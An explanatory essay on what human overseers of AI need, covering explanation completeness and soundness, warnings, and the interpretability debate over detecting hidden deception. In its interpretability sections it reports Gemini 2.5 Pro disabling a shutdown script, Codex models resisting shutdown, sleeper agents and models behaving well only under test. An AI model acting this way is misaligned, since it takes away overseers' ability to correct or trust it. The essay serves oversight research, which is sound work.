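# Complete explanations or warnings of likely failure: what human oversight of AI decisions needs

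## What counts as an explanation, a complete one, and a warning

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers need information about the system, and designers can give them an explanation of why it made a decision, or only a warning that the decision may be wrong. Researchers disagree about how complete the explanation must be and whether a warning alone would be enough.

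Take a bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans. The model takes in an applicant's income, savings, number of existing loans and postcode, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank approves at 0.5 and above. One applicant earns £30,000, has three loans outstanding and scores 0.38, so the bank refuses. A loan officer can overturn the refusal, and the bank could put any of the following on the officer's screen:

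- a list of influential features with a number for each, such as income −0.15 and existing loans −0.08;
- a counterfactual, which is a statement of what would have changed the result: with an income of £45,000, the applicant would have got the loan;
- a trace of the computation inside the model, from the four inputs through the intermediate quantities to the score;
- a confidence score, such as a 60% chance that the refusal is right;
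- a mark that reads "check this one", with no reason attached.

The feature list, the counterfactual and the trace are explanations, and the mark is a warning. Writers differ over whether the confidence score is an explanation. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, count a system's certainty as one ingredient of an explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from a survey of philosophy and psychology that people are better served by explanations that cite causes than by ones that cite probabilities. An officer who learns that the model was 60% sure knows how carefully to check the file but not which part to check, so the score is more useful as a warning than as an explanation.

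### Explanations from outside and inside the model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision produced after training, by a method separate from the decision. One widely used method is LIME, which *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes in its survey of the field. To explain the refusal, an analyst would make many copies of the application with small changes, run each copy through the model, and fit a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weights become the feature list. The weighted sum approximates the model only for applications similar to this one.

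The £45,000 counterfactual comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's general form, a counterfactual gives the actual values of certain variables, a second set of values, and the score that the second set would have produced with everything else constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. An analyst can find a counterfactual by altering inputs and watching the output, without looking inside the model. It therefore describes how the decision depends on outside facts and leaves out the model's internal logic.

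Several counterfactuals can be true at once. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) gives an example in which the applicant needs both a higher income ($35,000 instead of $30,000) and a higher balance ($400 instead of $200). Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the change in a counterfactual is sufficient to flip the decision but not necessary. The applicant would want the change they would find easiest, but the bank doesn't know which change that is.

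A mechanistic account explains an output by the computations inside the model that cause it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the ambition of this research as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. The raw trace on the officer's screen is far less complete, because someone still has to work out what the intermediate quantities represent and show that they produce the score. Researchers often do this one part at a time by isolating a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components that they claim produces a given behaviour.

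### Soundness and completeness

Soundness is the extent to which the statements in an explanation are true of the model. Many papers call it faithfulness. Completeness, in its ordinary sense, is how much of what caused the output the explanation covers. Kulesza and colleagues borrowed both words from formal logic, described them as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth", and varied the two separately in a study of a music recommender.

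If the officer reads only that low income pulled the score down, the explanation is sound but incomplete, because it is true but leaves out the three loans and the postcode. The officer may well conclude that the postcode played no part, although nobody claimed that. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) treat such inferences from omissions as a hazard that designers of explanations should anticipate.

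An explanation can also be complete but unsound. A list might include all four factors the model used, plus the applicant's age, which it did not use. More often the unsoundness comes from simplification. The bank might give the officer a points table that covers every factor and every applicant but subtracts a fixed number of points for each existing loan, even though existing loans affect the model's decision only below a certain income. Kulesza and colleagues class this kind of simplification as a loss of soundness, and the omission of part of the reasoning as a loss of completeness.

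Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, suggest measuring soundness by comparing the stand-in's outputs with the real model's. High agreement is limited evidence, because the two can reach the same outputs using different information. If income and postcode are correlated among the bank's customers, a stand-in that uses only income can reproduce most of the refusals that the model bases on postcode. In Sokol and Flach's view, the question of soundness does not arise when the same model both predicts and explains, as when a bank makes its decisions with a short weighted sum and shows people the weights.

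Soundness also depends on whether the explanation describes the model accurately, not on whether the model is right about the borrower. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, even though it is a bad reason for it. Similarly, the officer can have a sound explanation of a refusal that the bank should never have issued.

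### What "complete" can mean

The causes of a single decision have no natural stopping point, though some authors ask for all of them. A model may have marked an applicant down because low earners in its training data defaulted more often, but those people defaulted for reasons of their own, which had earlier causes. *How people detect incomplete explanations* starts from the same problem and asks why people still find some explanations more complete than others. It proposes that an explanation seems complete when a person can hold it in mind as one model, so a chain (A causes B, B causes C) should get a higher rating than a single cause with separate effects. If that is right, an officer's sense that an explanation is complete depends partly on how its causes are connected. Miller adds that people seldom want every cause. They ask why the bank refused instead of approving, and they accept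 one or two causes that make that difference.

A second meaning of completeness is coverage of all the model's decisions. Sokol and Flach distinguish explanations that are local (one prediction), for a cohort (a subgroup), and global (the whole model), and they use completeness for how well an explanation carries over to other cases. One measure is the share of cases to which the explanation applies. If "income under £45,000 and three loans" applies to 120 of the bank's last 1,000 decisions, its completeness is 0.12. Gilpin and colleagues similarly call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Their definition also requires accuracy, so it includes part of what other authors call soundness.

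Completeness may also refer to the whole internal mechanism. Gilpin and colleagues observe that publishing all of a network's parameters and mathematical operations gives a perfectly complete explanation, but nobody could read it. ResNet, an image classifier that was popular when they wrote, has about 50 million parameters and carries out some 10 billion operations to classify one picture. They conclude that completeness and intelligibility are hard to achieve together. Mechanistic researchers want a description of the same computation that people can understand, which is far harder to produce than a list of parameters and operations.

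The narrowest meaning is a technical rule about feature scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call a scoring method complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case at hand and its output for a baseline case:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Here F is the model, x the application, x′ the baseline and aᵢ the score of feature i. Suppose the baseline is a typical customer, whom the model scores at 0.60. The applicant's score of 0.38 is 0.22 lower, so the feature scores must sum to −0.22. Scores of −0.15 for income, −0.08 for loans, −0.03 for postcode and +0.04 for savings satisfy the rule.

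Sundararajan and colleagues describe the rule that scores must add up to the change in output only as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses stronger wording and calls the scores "a complete account of function change". But many sets of scores can add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is 0 and 0 and the input is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, credits the whole rise to the first number. Shapley–Shubik, a rival method from economics, credits half to each number. Both results obey the rule, and they concede that the choice between them seems somewhat subjective. Other researchers have since proved limits on what anyone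 can infer from scores of this kind.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives completeness another technical meaning, the degree to which a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a model's behaviour. For the loan model, the concepts might be "steady earnings" and "heavy debt".

### Warnings, misses and false alarms

A warning is a signal that an output may be wrong or harmful, with or without a reason. Flagging an output means attaching a warning to it. The signal can come from the model's own confidence, from a second system that checks outputs, or from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as harmful intent from a model's internal activity. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) gives an example of the second kind, a monitor for unfair decisions. Its users at least learn that they should check whether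 an output is plausible. With experience, they may also learn enough about the monitored system from the warnings to predict which cases it will treat unfairly.

A warning system fails when it gives no warning about a wrong output (a miss) or warns about a right one (a false alarm). Say the bank decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. The base rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are wrong or harmful, is 5%. If the system flags 100 applications, 40 of which were wrongly decided, it produces 10 misses and 60 false alarms. Flagging more applications usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

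These terms come from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The officer can therefore miss a bad refusal even after the warning system has flagged it, by glancing at the flag and letting the refusal stand. Accepting a wrong AI output is called overreliance.

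Counting misses requires knowing which decisions were wrong, which is difficult with loans. A rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. A refusal can also be unfair even when the bank has estimated the risk of default accurately.

Designers build a targeted warning to catch a kind of failure that someone has already named. The bank might flag every refusal that would become an approval if the postcode were different, because a staff member worried about discrimination by neighbourhood. An unforeseen failure is a kind that nobody had named when the bank designed its oversight. Perhaps a partner firm starts to send monthly incomes where the model expects annual ones. The postcode warning isn't designed to catch that, but a general alarm that responds to anything unusual might. Gaube and colleagues list cues for overseers that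 include outputs that depart from the expected pattern and signs of a mismatch between training and use. Such a mismatch is called a distribution shift, which means that the data a tool receives in use differ from the data on which people built or tested it. General alarms can still miss failures that look like ordinary business.

### The overseer's four tasks

How much an overseer needs to know depends on the job. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), overseers detect failures during operation, flag or overwrite bad outputs, stop the system, or call in developers who can adapt it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer uses patients' reports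 to order retraining. Wachter and colleagues take the perspective of the person affected. Together, these sources suggest four tasks, which fall to different people at the bank.

| Task | Who does it at the bank | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or override one decision | The loan officer | Whether this refusal is wrong |
| Approve a model for use | A risk committee, before launch or after an update | How the model will treat applicants it has not yet met |
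| Find and repair a fault | Developers, after a run of bad refusals | What in the model or its data produces the error, and whether a change removes it |
| Answer the person affected | Staff who handle complaints | Why the bank refused, what grounds there are to contest it, and what the applicant could change |

The last row is based on the three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for explanations to the people affected. They argue that none of these aims depends on the model's internal logic.

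An overseer needs more than information. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements from earlier work: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. Explanations and warnings mainly serve the need for knowledge. An officer whose manager reverses every override gains little from an explanation or a warning. In its 2025 guidance, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

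The main positions on what overseers should get are far apart. Bereska and Gavves consider understanding AI systems' inner workings critical for safety, and the research programme they review aims for a complete understanding. Rudin wants lenders and courts to use models that people can read directly, instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Gilpin and colleagues want explanations that users can expand from a simple version towards a complete one, and they call it unethical to win trust with a simplification whose limits users cannot understand. Miller wants designers to select a few causes that fit the question, as people do when they explain things to each other. Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactuals for the people affected. Those who favour warnings alone argue that the loan officer knows how to assess a loan and needs to know only which files to open.

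## The argument among interpretability researchers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside neural networks and disagree about how much of a model people need to understand. They argue mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The dispute matters for approving a model for use and repairing its faults, but much less for checking a single decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey six approaches in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Of these, the ambitious and pragmatic approaches differ most over how complete an explanation should be. Ambitious researchers want a full account of how a model works, while pragmatic researchers want tools that make models safer soon and accept that these will leave much of the model unexplained.

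Both groups worry most about faults that a model might hide. Someone will eventually notice if a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but a chatbot that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass every test its developers set, and the committee that approves it will see nothing wrong.

### Arguments for full understanding

Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), makes the case for looking inside. Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

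- Developers train a language model instead of programming it, so they don't know in any detail why it does what it does.
- Training might give the model a tendency to deceive people or to seek power.
- A deceptive model would behave well under observation, so good behaviour is weak evidence that it is honest.
- Developers who want to rule out such tendencies therefore need to see how the model works inside.

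He compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. An interviewer may learn something from the answers but shouldn't rely on them.

These premises support looking inside a model, but they don't establish how much developers have to see. Amodei's own targets are closer to a good warning system than to a complete account. In the long run he hopes for a "brain scan", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deceit, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". A tool like that would miss some problems and could find others without explaining them. Amodei also writes that interpretability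 is not all-or-nothing and that each advance helps somewhat.

Elsewhere in the essay he hopes for more, suggesting that developers who could see inside a model might block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time. That would require knowing every route to a forbidden answer, whereas a good detector could catch most problems without that knowledge. The difference matters to a risk committee because the problems a detector misses may be the best hidden ones.

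The comparison with medicine also has a weakness. Radiologists learned to read scans by studying patients whose diseases other doctors later confirmed. When Amodei wrote, he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, so developers had no comparable set of confirmed cases to test a model scan on.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work.

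One argument for mechanistic understanding is that it makes diagnosis easier. Programmers often look for a bug by making the program print a few values as it runs, but each value reveals little and together they can mislead. With a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its state, programmers suddenly see wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour equally well, for example in judging whether the model is scheming (secretly working against its developers).

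The debugging analogy supports a goal short of full understanding. A programmer with a debugger needs to be able to inspect any part of the program, but reads only the code around the fault. A commenter under Gao's post makes a similar objection, that a plan for debugging would look quite different from a plan for understanding everything. However, a debugger displays variables that programmers have named, whereas the numbers inside a neural network have no labels. Researchers would need to work out what many of those numbers mean before they could inspect even one part, so debugging on demand may itself require a lot of general understanding.

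Gao's other reason is that safeguards may stop working on future AI systems, which will probably differ greatly from present ones. Developers can't tell when a safeguard will stop working unless they know why it works. With that knowledge, they can tell which changes would break it, or at least get some notice before it fails. Gao compares working without it to fixing software by switching settings at random until it runs again.

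Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads the whole application form. The model marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and developers stop this by adding an instruction. The instruction may work because the model now ignores postcodes, or because it ignores everything in the address box. The bank's tests give the same results in either case. But if the model ignores only the address box, the fix will fail when someone moves the postcode to another part of the form.

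This is a strong argument for using explanations when a committee approves updates and has to judge whether old safeguards still hold. The committee needs a sound explanation of only one mechanism, not the whole model. But it needs a complete explanation if it also wants to know that nothing else in the model can get round the safeguard. The model might, for instance, infer the neighbourhood from the name of the applicant's employer.

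Gao acknowledges that the goal is far off. Researchers have no watertight definition of full understanding, and full understanding may be impossible. They can still test explanations of a model's features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent one concept. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can simulate its activity from the written explanation alone, put the simulated values into the model, and check that the model performs as well as before. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can scramble everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and run the same check. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use looser versions and tighten them as their methods improve. Gao takes the zeros as evidence that the field has a clear way to measure progress. But a committee that has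 to decide this year whether to approve a model can only conclude that it won't get a complete explanation of that model.

Another commenter under Gao's post argues that many safety methods look for a signal of bad behaviour and then change the model until the signal disappears. This may remove the behaviour, or it may only teach the model to hide the signal. Developers who understand the cause can correct it directly, and the commenter expects a deeper understanding to be harder to evade. The argument applies to repairing a model, but an overseer who uses a warning only to stop an output, and never to retrain the model, puts much less pressure on it to hide the signal.

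### Arguments for partial tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once shared the ambitious goal and has given it up. Neel Nanda, a researcher there and one of the founding figures of the field, now considers its most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the team's reasons:

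- Researchers with a very incomplete understanding of models have already produced results that help with safety.
- Near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach.
- Dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, so work that pays off soon is especially valuable.
- More researchers should therefore choose a concrete safety problem and use the simplest method that solves it.

The team supports the first premise with cases including Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested without understanding it in depth. The team's own investigation of shutdown resistance shows more clearly how little understanding can be enough.

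In that investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and ran a command to get each new one. Before it had finished them all, it received a message saying that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model could disable the shutdown script and sometimes did, including in some cases where the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like the model was protecting itself.

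The researchers first read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. They hypothesized that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they rewrote the instructions to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They had diagnosed and removed the fault without examining the model's internal computations.

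The result supports using partial tools for repair, particularly because the researchers tested their explanation by changing the supposed cause. But Google DeepMind reports that Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The team suspects that models trained for coding are drawn to anything that resembles a coding puzzle, but couldn't check this without access to their internals. The fix worked perfectly on one model but sometimes failed on others for unknown reasons, which is the kind of failure Gao warns about. Even so, a full account of Gemini might not have predicted how another company's models would behave.

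The second premise, that full reverse-engineering is far off, draws on the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which researchers hope corresponds to a single concept. During 2024 the team measured its progress by how accurately the features could reconstruct the original activity. The error shrank but stayed above zero, and nobody could say what the reduction meant for the tool's usefulness.

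The team learned more when it tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on their features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but for the most part it didn't. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a given person. Fuller coverage of a model's activity therefore did not reliably improve detection of faults already identified, but it was useful for suggesting what else might be going on, which matters for unforeseen failures.

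The team proposes measuring progress with proxy tasks instead, which researchers can try today in place of a goal they can't yet test. It warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model's reasoning contains an explicit admission, such as "I should lie now", could score extremely well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely. The team tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy might differ from the real goal and to test on different kinds of data.

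That advice helps with the differences a researcher can imagine. If nobody has thought of a particular way to deceive, no benchmark will include it, and a high score won't show whether a detector can catch it. Targeted warnings have the same problem because their designers rely on such tests.

Judging interpretability by results on tasks may also discourage the research that leads to understanding. Examining a model's internals usually takes more work than rewriting a prompt or reading a chain of thought. If every method is judged by the same score, researchers will stop studying internals wherever another method scores higher, even if the work taught people something important about how the model works. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay makes a related point, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories.

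Google DeepMind researchers answer part of this objection. They accept that some interpretability researchers should follow their curiosity, and they point out that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers who claim that a model's refusals depend on one direction in its internal activity can predict that removing that direction will make the model stop refusing, then test the prediction. A successful prediction is good evidence that the explanation is sound, but it gives little indication of how much of the model remains unexplained.

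### The problem of proving a negative

A committee deciding whether to approve a model wants to know that something is absent, such as a hidden tendency to deceive. Researchers who search for a deceptive mechanism and find none may have missed it. It is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule one out.

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. How reassuring the report is can be worked out under some simple assumptions. Say the committee starts with a 10% suspicion that the model contains a deceptive mechanism. The researchers examine a share c of the model and would recognise the mechanism if they came across it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that the model still contains one after a clean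 search is

0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − c))

| Share of the model examined | Probability of a deceptive mechanism after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |
| 99.99% | 0.0011% |

No share below 100% gives a proof, but on these numbers many committees would be content with 99%.

The assumption that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model is doubtful. Google DeepMind describes networks as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the legible part. Deception might belong there, since it takes planning and planning may leave a clear structure. It might also be in the tail, especially if training has rewarded the model for hiding it. If there is an even chance that a deceptive mechanism, should the model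 have one, lies in the 1% that nobody has explained, then finding nothing in the other 99% still leaves a 5.3% probability that the model has one. That is nearly fifty times the figure in the table. The percentage explained is therefore of little use for judging the risk without some knowledge of what kind of mechanisms the unexplained part contains.

A commenter under Gao's post doubts that anyone could reach a perfect answer, and considers several versions of the ambitious goal. In one, a person understands the whole AI system and can answer any question about it. The commenter thinks this is out of reach because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human could hold it all. In a more modest version, a person can answer any particular question given enough time. But the commenter argues that a perfect answer to even one question must show that no hidden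 structure anywhere in the system invalidates it, so the person still has to deal with the whole system.

The remaining option is answers that are well supported but unproven, about which the commenter used to be more hopeful. When researchers disable one part of a network, other components tend to take over its work, which is called self-repair. Some components also counteract the output of others. Both effects make experiments hard to interpret. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious, but wants the research to continue because its results may carry over to very different AI systems.

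This objection rules out any promise of certainty, but it does much less damage to Amodei's aim of detecting most problems with high probability. Behavioural testing faces the same difficulty, because tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives identical answers. The difficulty of proving a negative is therefore a reason to distrust every claim that something is absent, and it doesn't favour warnings in particular.

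Developers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid having to prove that the rest was harmless. One way would be to build a new system from only the part they understood, so that anything hidden in the rest would never run. Their account of that part would have to be precise enough to run as a program, and the new system would have to remain useful without the rest. They would also need to be sure that the understood part did nothing they had missed. A correctly labelled feature can still transmit other information through the exact strength of its activity, and parts that look harmless separately may be harmful together.

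A less demanding approach asks whether deception is common and increasing from one model to the next, or rare and decreasing. Researchers can estimate this from a sample, much as a factory inspects some of its products. The estimate would help a developer judge whether its training methods are improving, but it would be poor protection against a model that deceives people rarely and only when a great deal is at stake.

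Overseers can also combine several imperfect checks. If one check misses 20% of harmful outputs and another misses 10%, only 2% get past both when their misses are unrelated. But if the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses, 10% get past both and the weaker check adds nothing. One strength of interpretability that Google DeepMind lists is that it can provide evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. A tool that reads a model's internals can therefore be worth having even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test.

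A mathematician commenting under Gao's post raises the possibility that researchers might find a good mechanistic explanation for each kind of input without ever finding one that covers them all. Separate explanations could be enough for an overseer who watches a model in use, provided that something warns the overseer when none of them covers an input. A committee, however, would need to know in advance which inputs the model will receive.

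### Models built to be understood

Rudin argues that a complete explanation produced separately from a model would equal the model, so a bank using the model to decide on loans would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model only in some cases is wrong in the others, and the loan officer can't tell which those are. She concludes that people should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high.

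The argument is hard to answer when the explanation is a stand-in model. If a points table reproduces 90% of the bank's decisions, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the applicants in that 10% may be the ones who complain. The argument is weaker against a mechanistic account. Engineers can completely describe how an engine works and still need the engine, and an account of a network's computations could likewise be entirely true yet far too slow to run in the network's place.

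Rudin's recommendation also depends on whether a readable model can do the task. A readable model may well be able to make a loan decision based on four numbers, but nobody has one that can do what a large language model does. Google DeepMind sees some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the methods will become efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

Gao's team is trying to make complete explanations practical on a small scale by training language models whose internal connections are sparse, so that each behaviour depends on few parts. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao reports that half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the sparse models,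 and that a person can often understand the resulting circuit fully in a day. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team built new models to be easier to interpret and the earlier researchers worked on an existing one. Parts picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

Barez and colleagues observe that this kind of work blurs the line between the two programmes, since it pursues the ambitious goal through a practical change to how people build models. It does not yet help a committee that has to approve a model someone else has already trained.

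### When mechanism matters, and false confidence

Barez and colleagues rate the pragmatic approach as quick to have an impact, easy to apply to large models, and moderately robust against a deceptive model. They rate the ambitious approach as slow and hard to scale, but highly robust against deception, and recommend it to those whose main goal is a long-term guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent. The high robustness rating reflects what a complete account would offer if someone had one. They note that the results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that it is unclear whether they will transfer to the most advanced models.

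Some interpretability researchers report that their field does not agree on whether safety requires mechanistic understanding at all. If someone could guarantee by other means that a system was safe, an overseer might not need to know how it worked. They consider mechanistic analysis indispensable for the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. Their example is sleeper agents, models that behave normally until they meet a hidden trigger. Such a model can pass standard behavioural tests, but MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can be detected from its internal activity.

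The example supports looking inside a model, but it doesn't show that explanations must be complete. A detector that reads internal activity can flag a sleeper agent without revealing how the trigger works. The need to understand the mechanism is clearer when developers have to repair a model. Barez and colleagues imagine that testers get bomb-making instructions from a model by threatening to delete it. The test shows that the safeguard failed, but not which part failed or what developers should change.

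People may believe that a model is safe because researchers have analysed part of it, which Barez and colleagues consider perhaps the most insidious risk in the field. In one of their hypothetical cases, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. But the team has overlooked features that contribute to deception despite their innocent descriptions. In another case, researchers remove a deceptive circuit and report success, but a backup route then emerges in the model. Even if one circuit is sufficient to produce a behaviour in the test examples, other circuits may be able to produce it too.

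More careful work reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Barez and colleagues recount studies of small networks trained on group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic that includes combining the rotations of a shape. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm the networks had learned. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered them. These networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model, and their task had an exact mathematical description. Since two rigorous accounts by specialists proved incomplete even under those conditions, an overseer should be wary of any claim to have explained a large model completely.

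Barez and colleagues ask researchers to state how much they examined and with which tools. For instance, researchers who find no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component contributes to an output) should report that result and not claim that no such circuit exists. Barez and colleagues also want behavioural and adversarial tests alongside any mechanistic analysis.

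They do not think developers should generally wait for complete understanding, because waiting could delay useful products and the feedback from using them. For ordinary services, partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may already be acceptable. They would let developers release such systems once they meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains. Those cases include the decisions people most want explained, but no one can yet completely explain a large language model's decisions. A committee in such a domain can choose a simpler model, restrict what the large one may do, or refuse approval.

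## What can be proved about complete accounts and about warnings

Researchers have proved limits on what people can learn from some explanations, and guarantees for some kinds of warning. All the results depend on assumptions, and most concern models far simpler than a chatbot. The results about feature scores matter most to staff who respond to the person affected by a decision. Proofs built on mechanistic accounts could help a committee approve a model, and the theory of warnings mainly concerns checking single decisions.

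### Feature scores that add up

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, obeys the technical rule of completeness, so its scores sum to the output minus the baseline output. To calculate them, an analyst moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual case x and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

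In a model that multiplies two features, F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual case of (1, 1), both features equal t at point t on the line between them. The output's rate of change with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals t, and the average of t between 0 and 1 is 1/2. So x₁ scores 1/2, as does x₂ by the same calculation. The scores sum to 1, as the rule requires. But setting either feature back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so neither score equals the effect of removing that feature.

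Other models give the same scores. Suppose three banks combine income (x₁) and savings (x₂), both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in different ways.

| How the bank combines income and savings | Score for each | Output with income set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Requires both: x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Takes the average: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accepts either: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |

An applicant who expects to lose their job would want to know which of the three banks they are dealing with, but all three would give them the same scores.

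Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem arises for every scoring method that is both complete and linear. Their baseline can be a collection of cases, so a method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its contribution were the entire model. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over all the combinations of other features that might be present.

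The theorem is about a person who sees the scores and wants to know what happens to the output if one feature goes up or down somewhat. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and some baseline cases lie outside the range in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple behaviour, made of joined straight lines, outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

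Suppose the person wants to tell apart two possible behaviours, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls. Call the worst-case chance of a right answer the specificity if the model behaves the first way, and the sensitivity if it behaves the second way. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2. No way of reading the scores can therefore guarantee better results than a coin.

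A loan model that uses only income shows why. Suppose the applicant's output is 0.38 and the average over the baseline customers is 0.53. Completeness then requires the score for income to be 0.38 − 0.53 = −0.15, whatever the model does near the applicant's income of £30,000. An extra £1,000 could raise the output in one such model and lower it in another, and both could be made to average 0.53 by adjusting their outputs for much richer or poorer customers. An applicant who took −0.15 as advice to earn more would be right about only one of these models.

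This is a worst-case result. Ordinary training might favour models whose scores are a better guide, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. In one very simple family, the score has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. The researchers also trained small networks on eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and varied each feature to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the output at the case itself) did much better on some tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image tests were demanding because they concerned the effect of single pixels.

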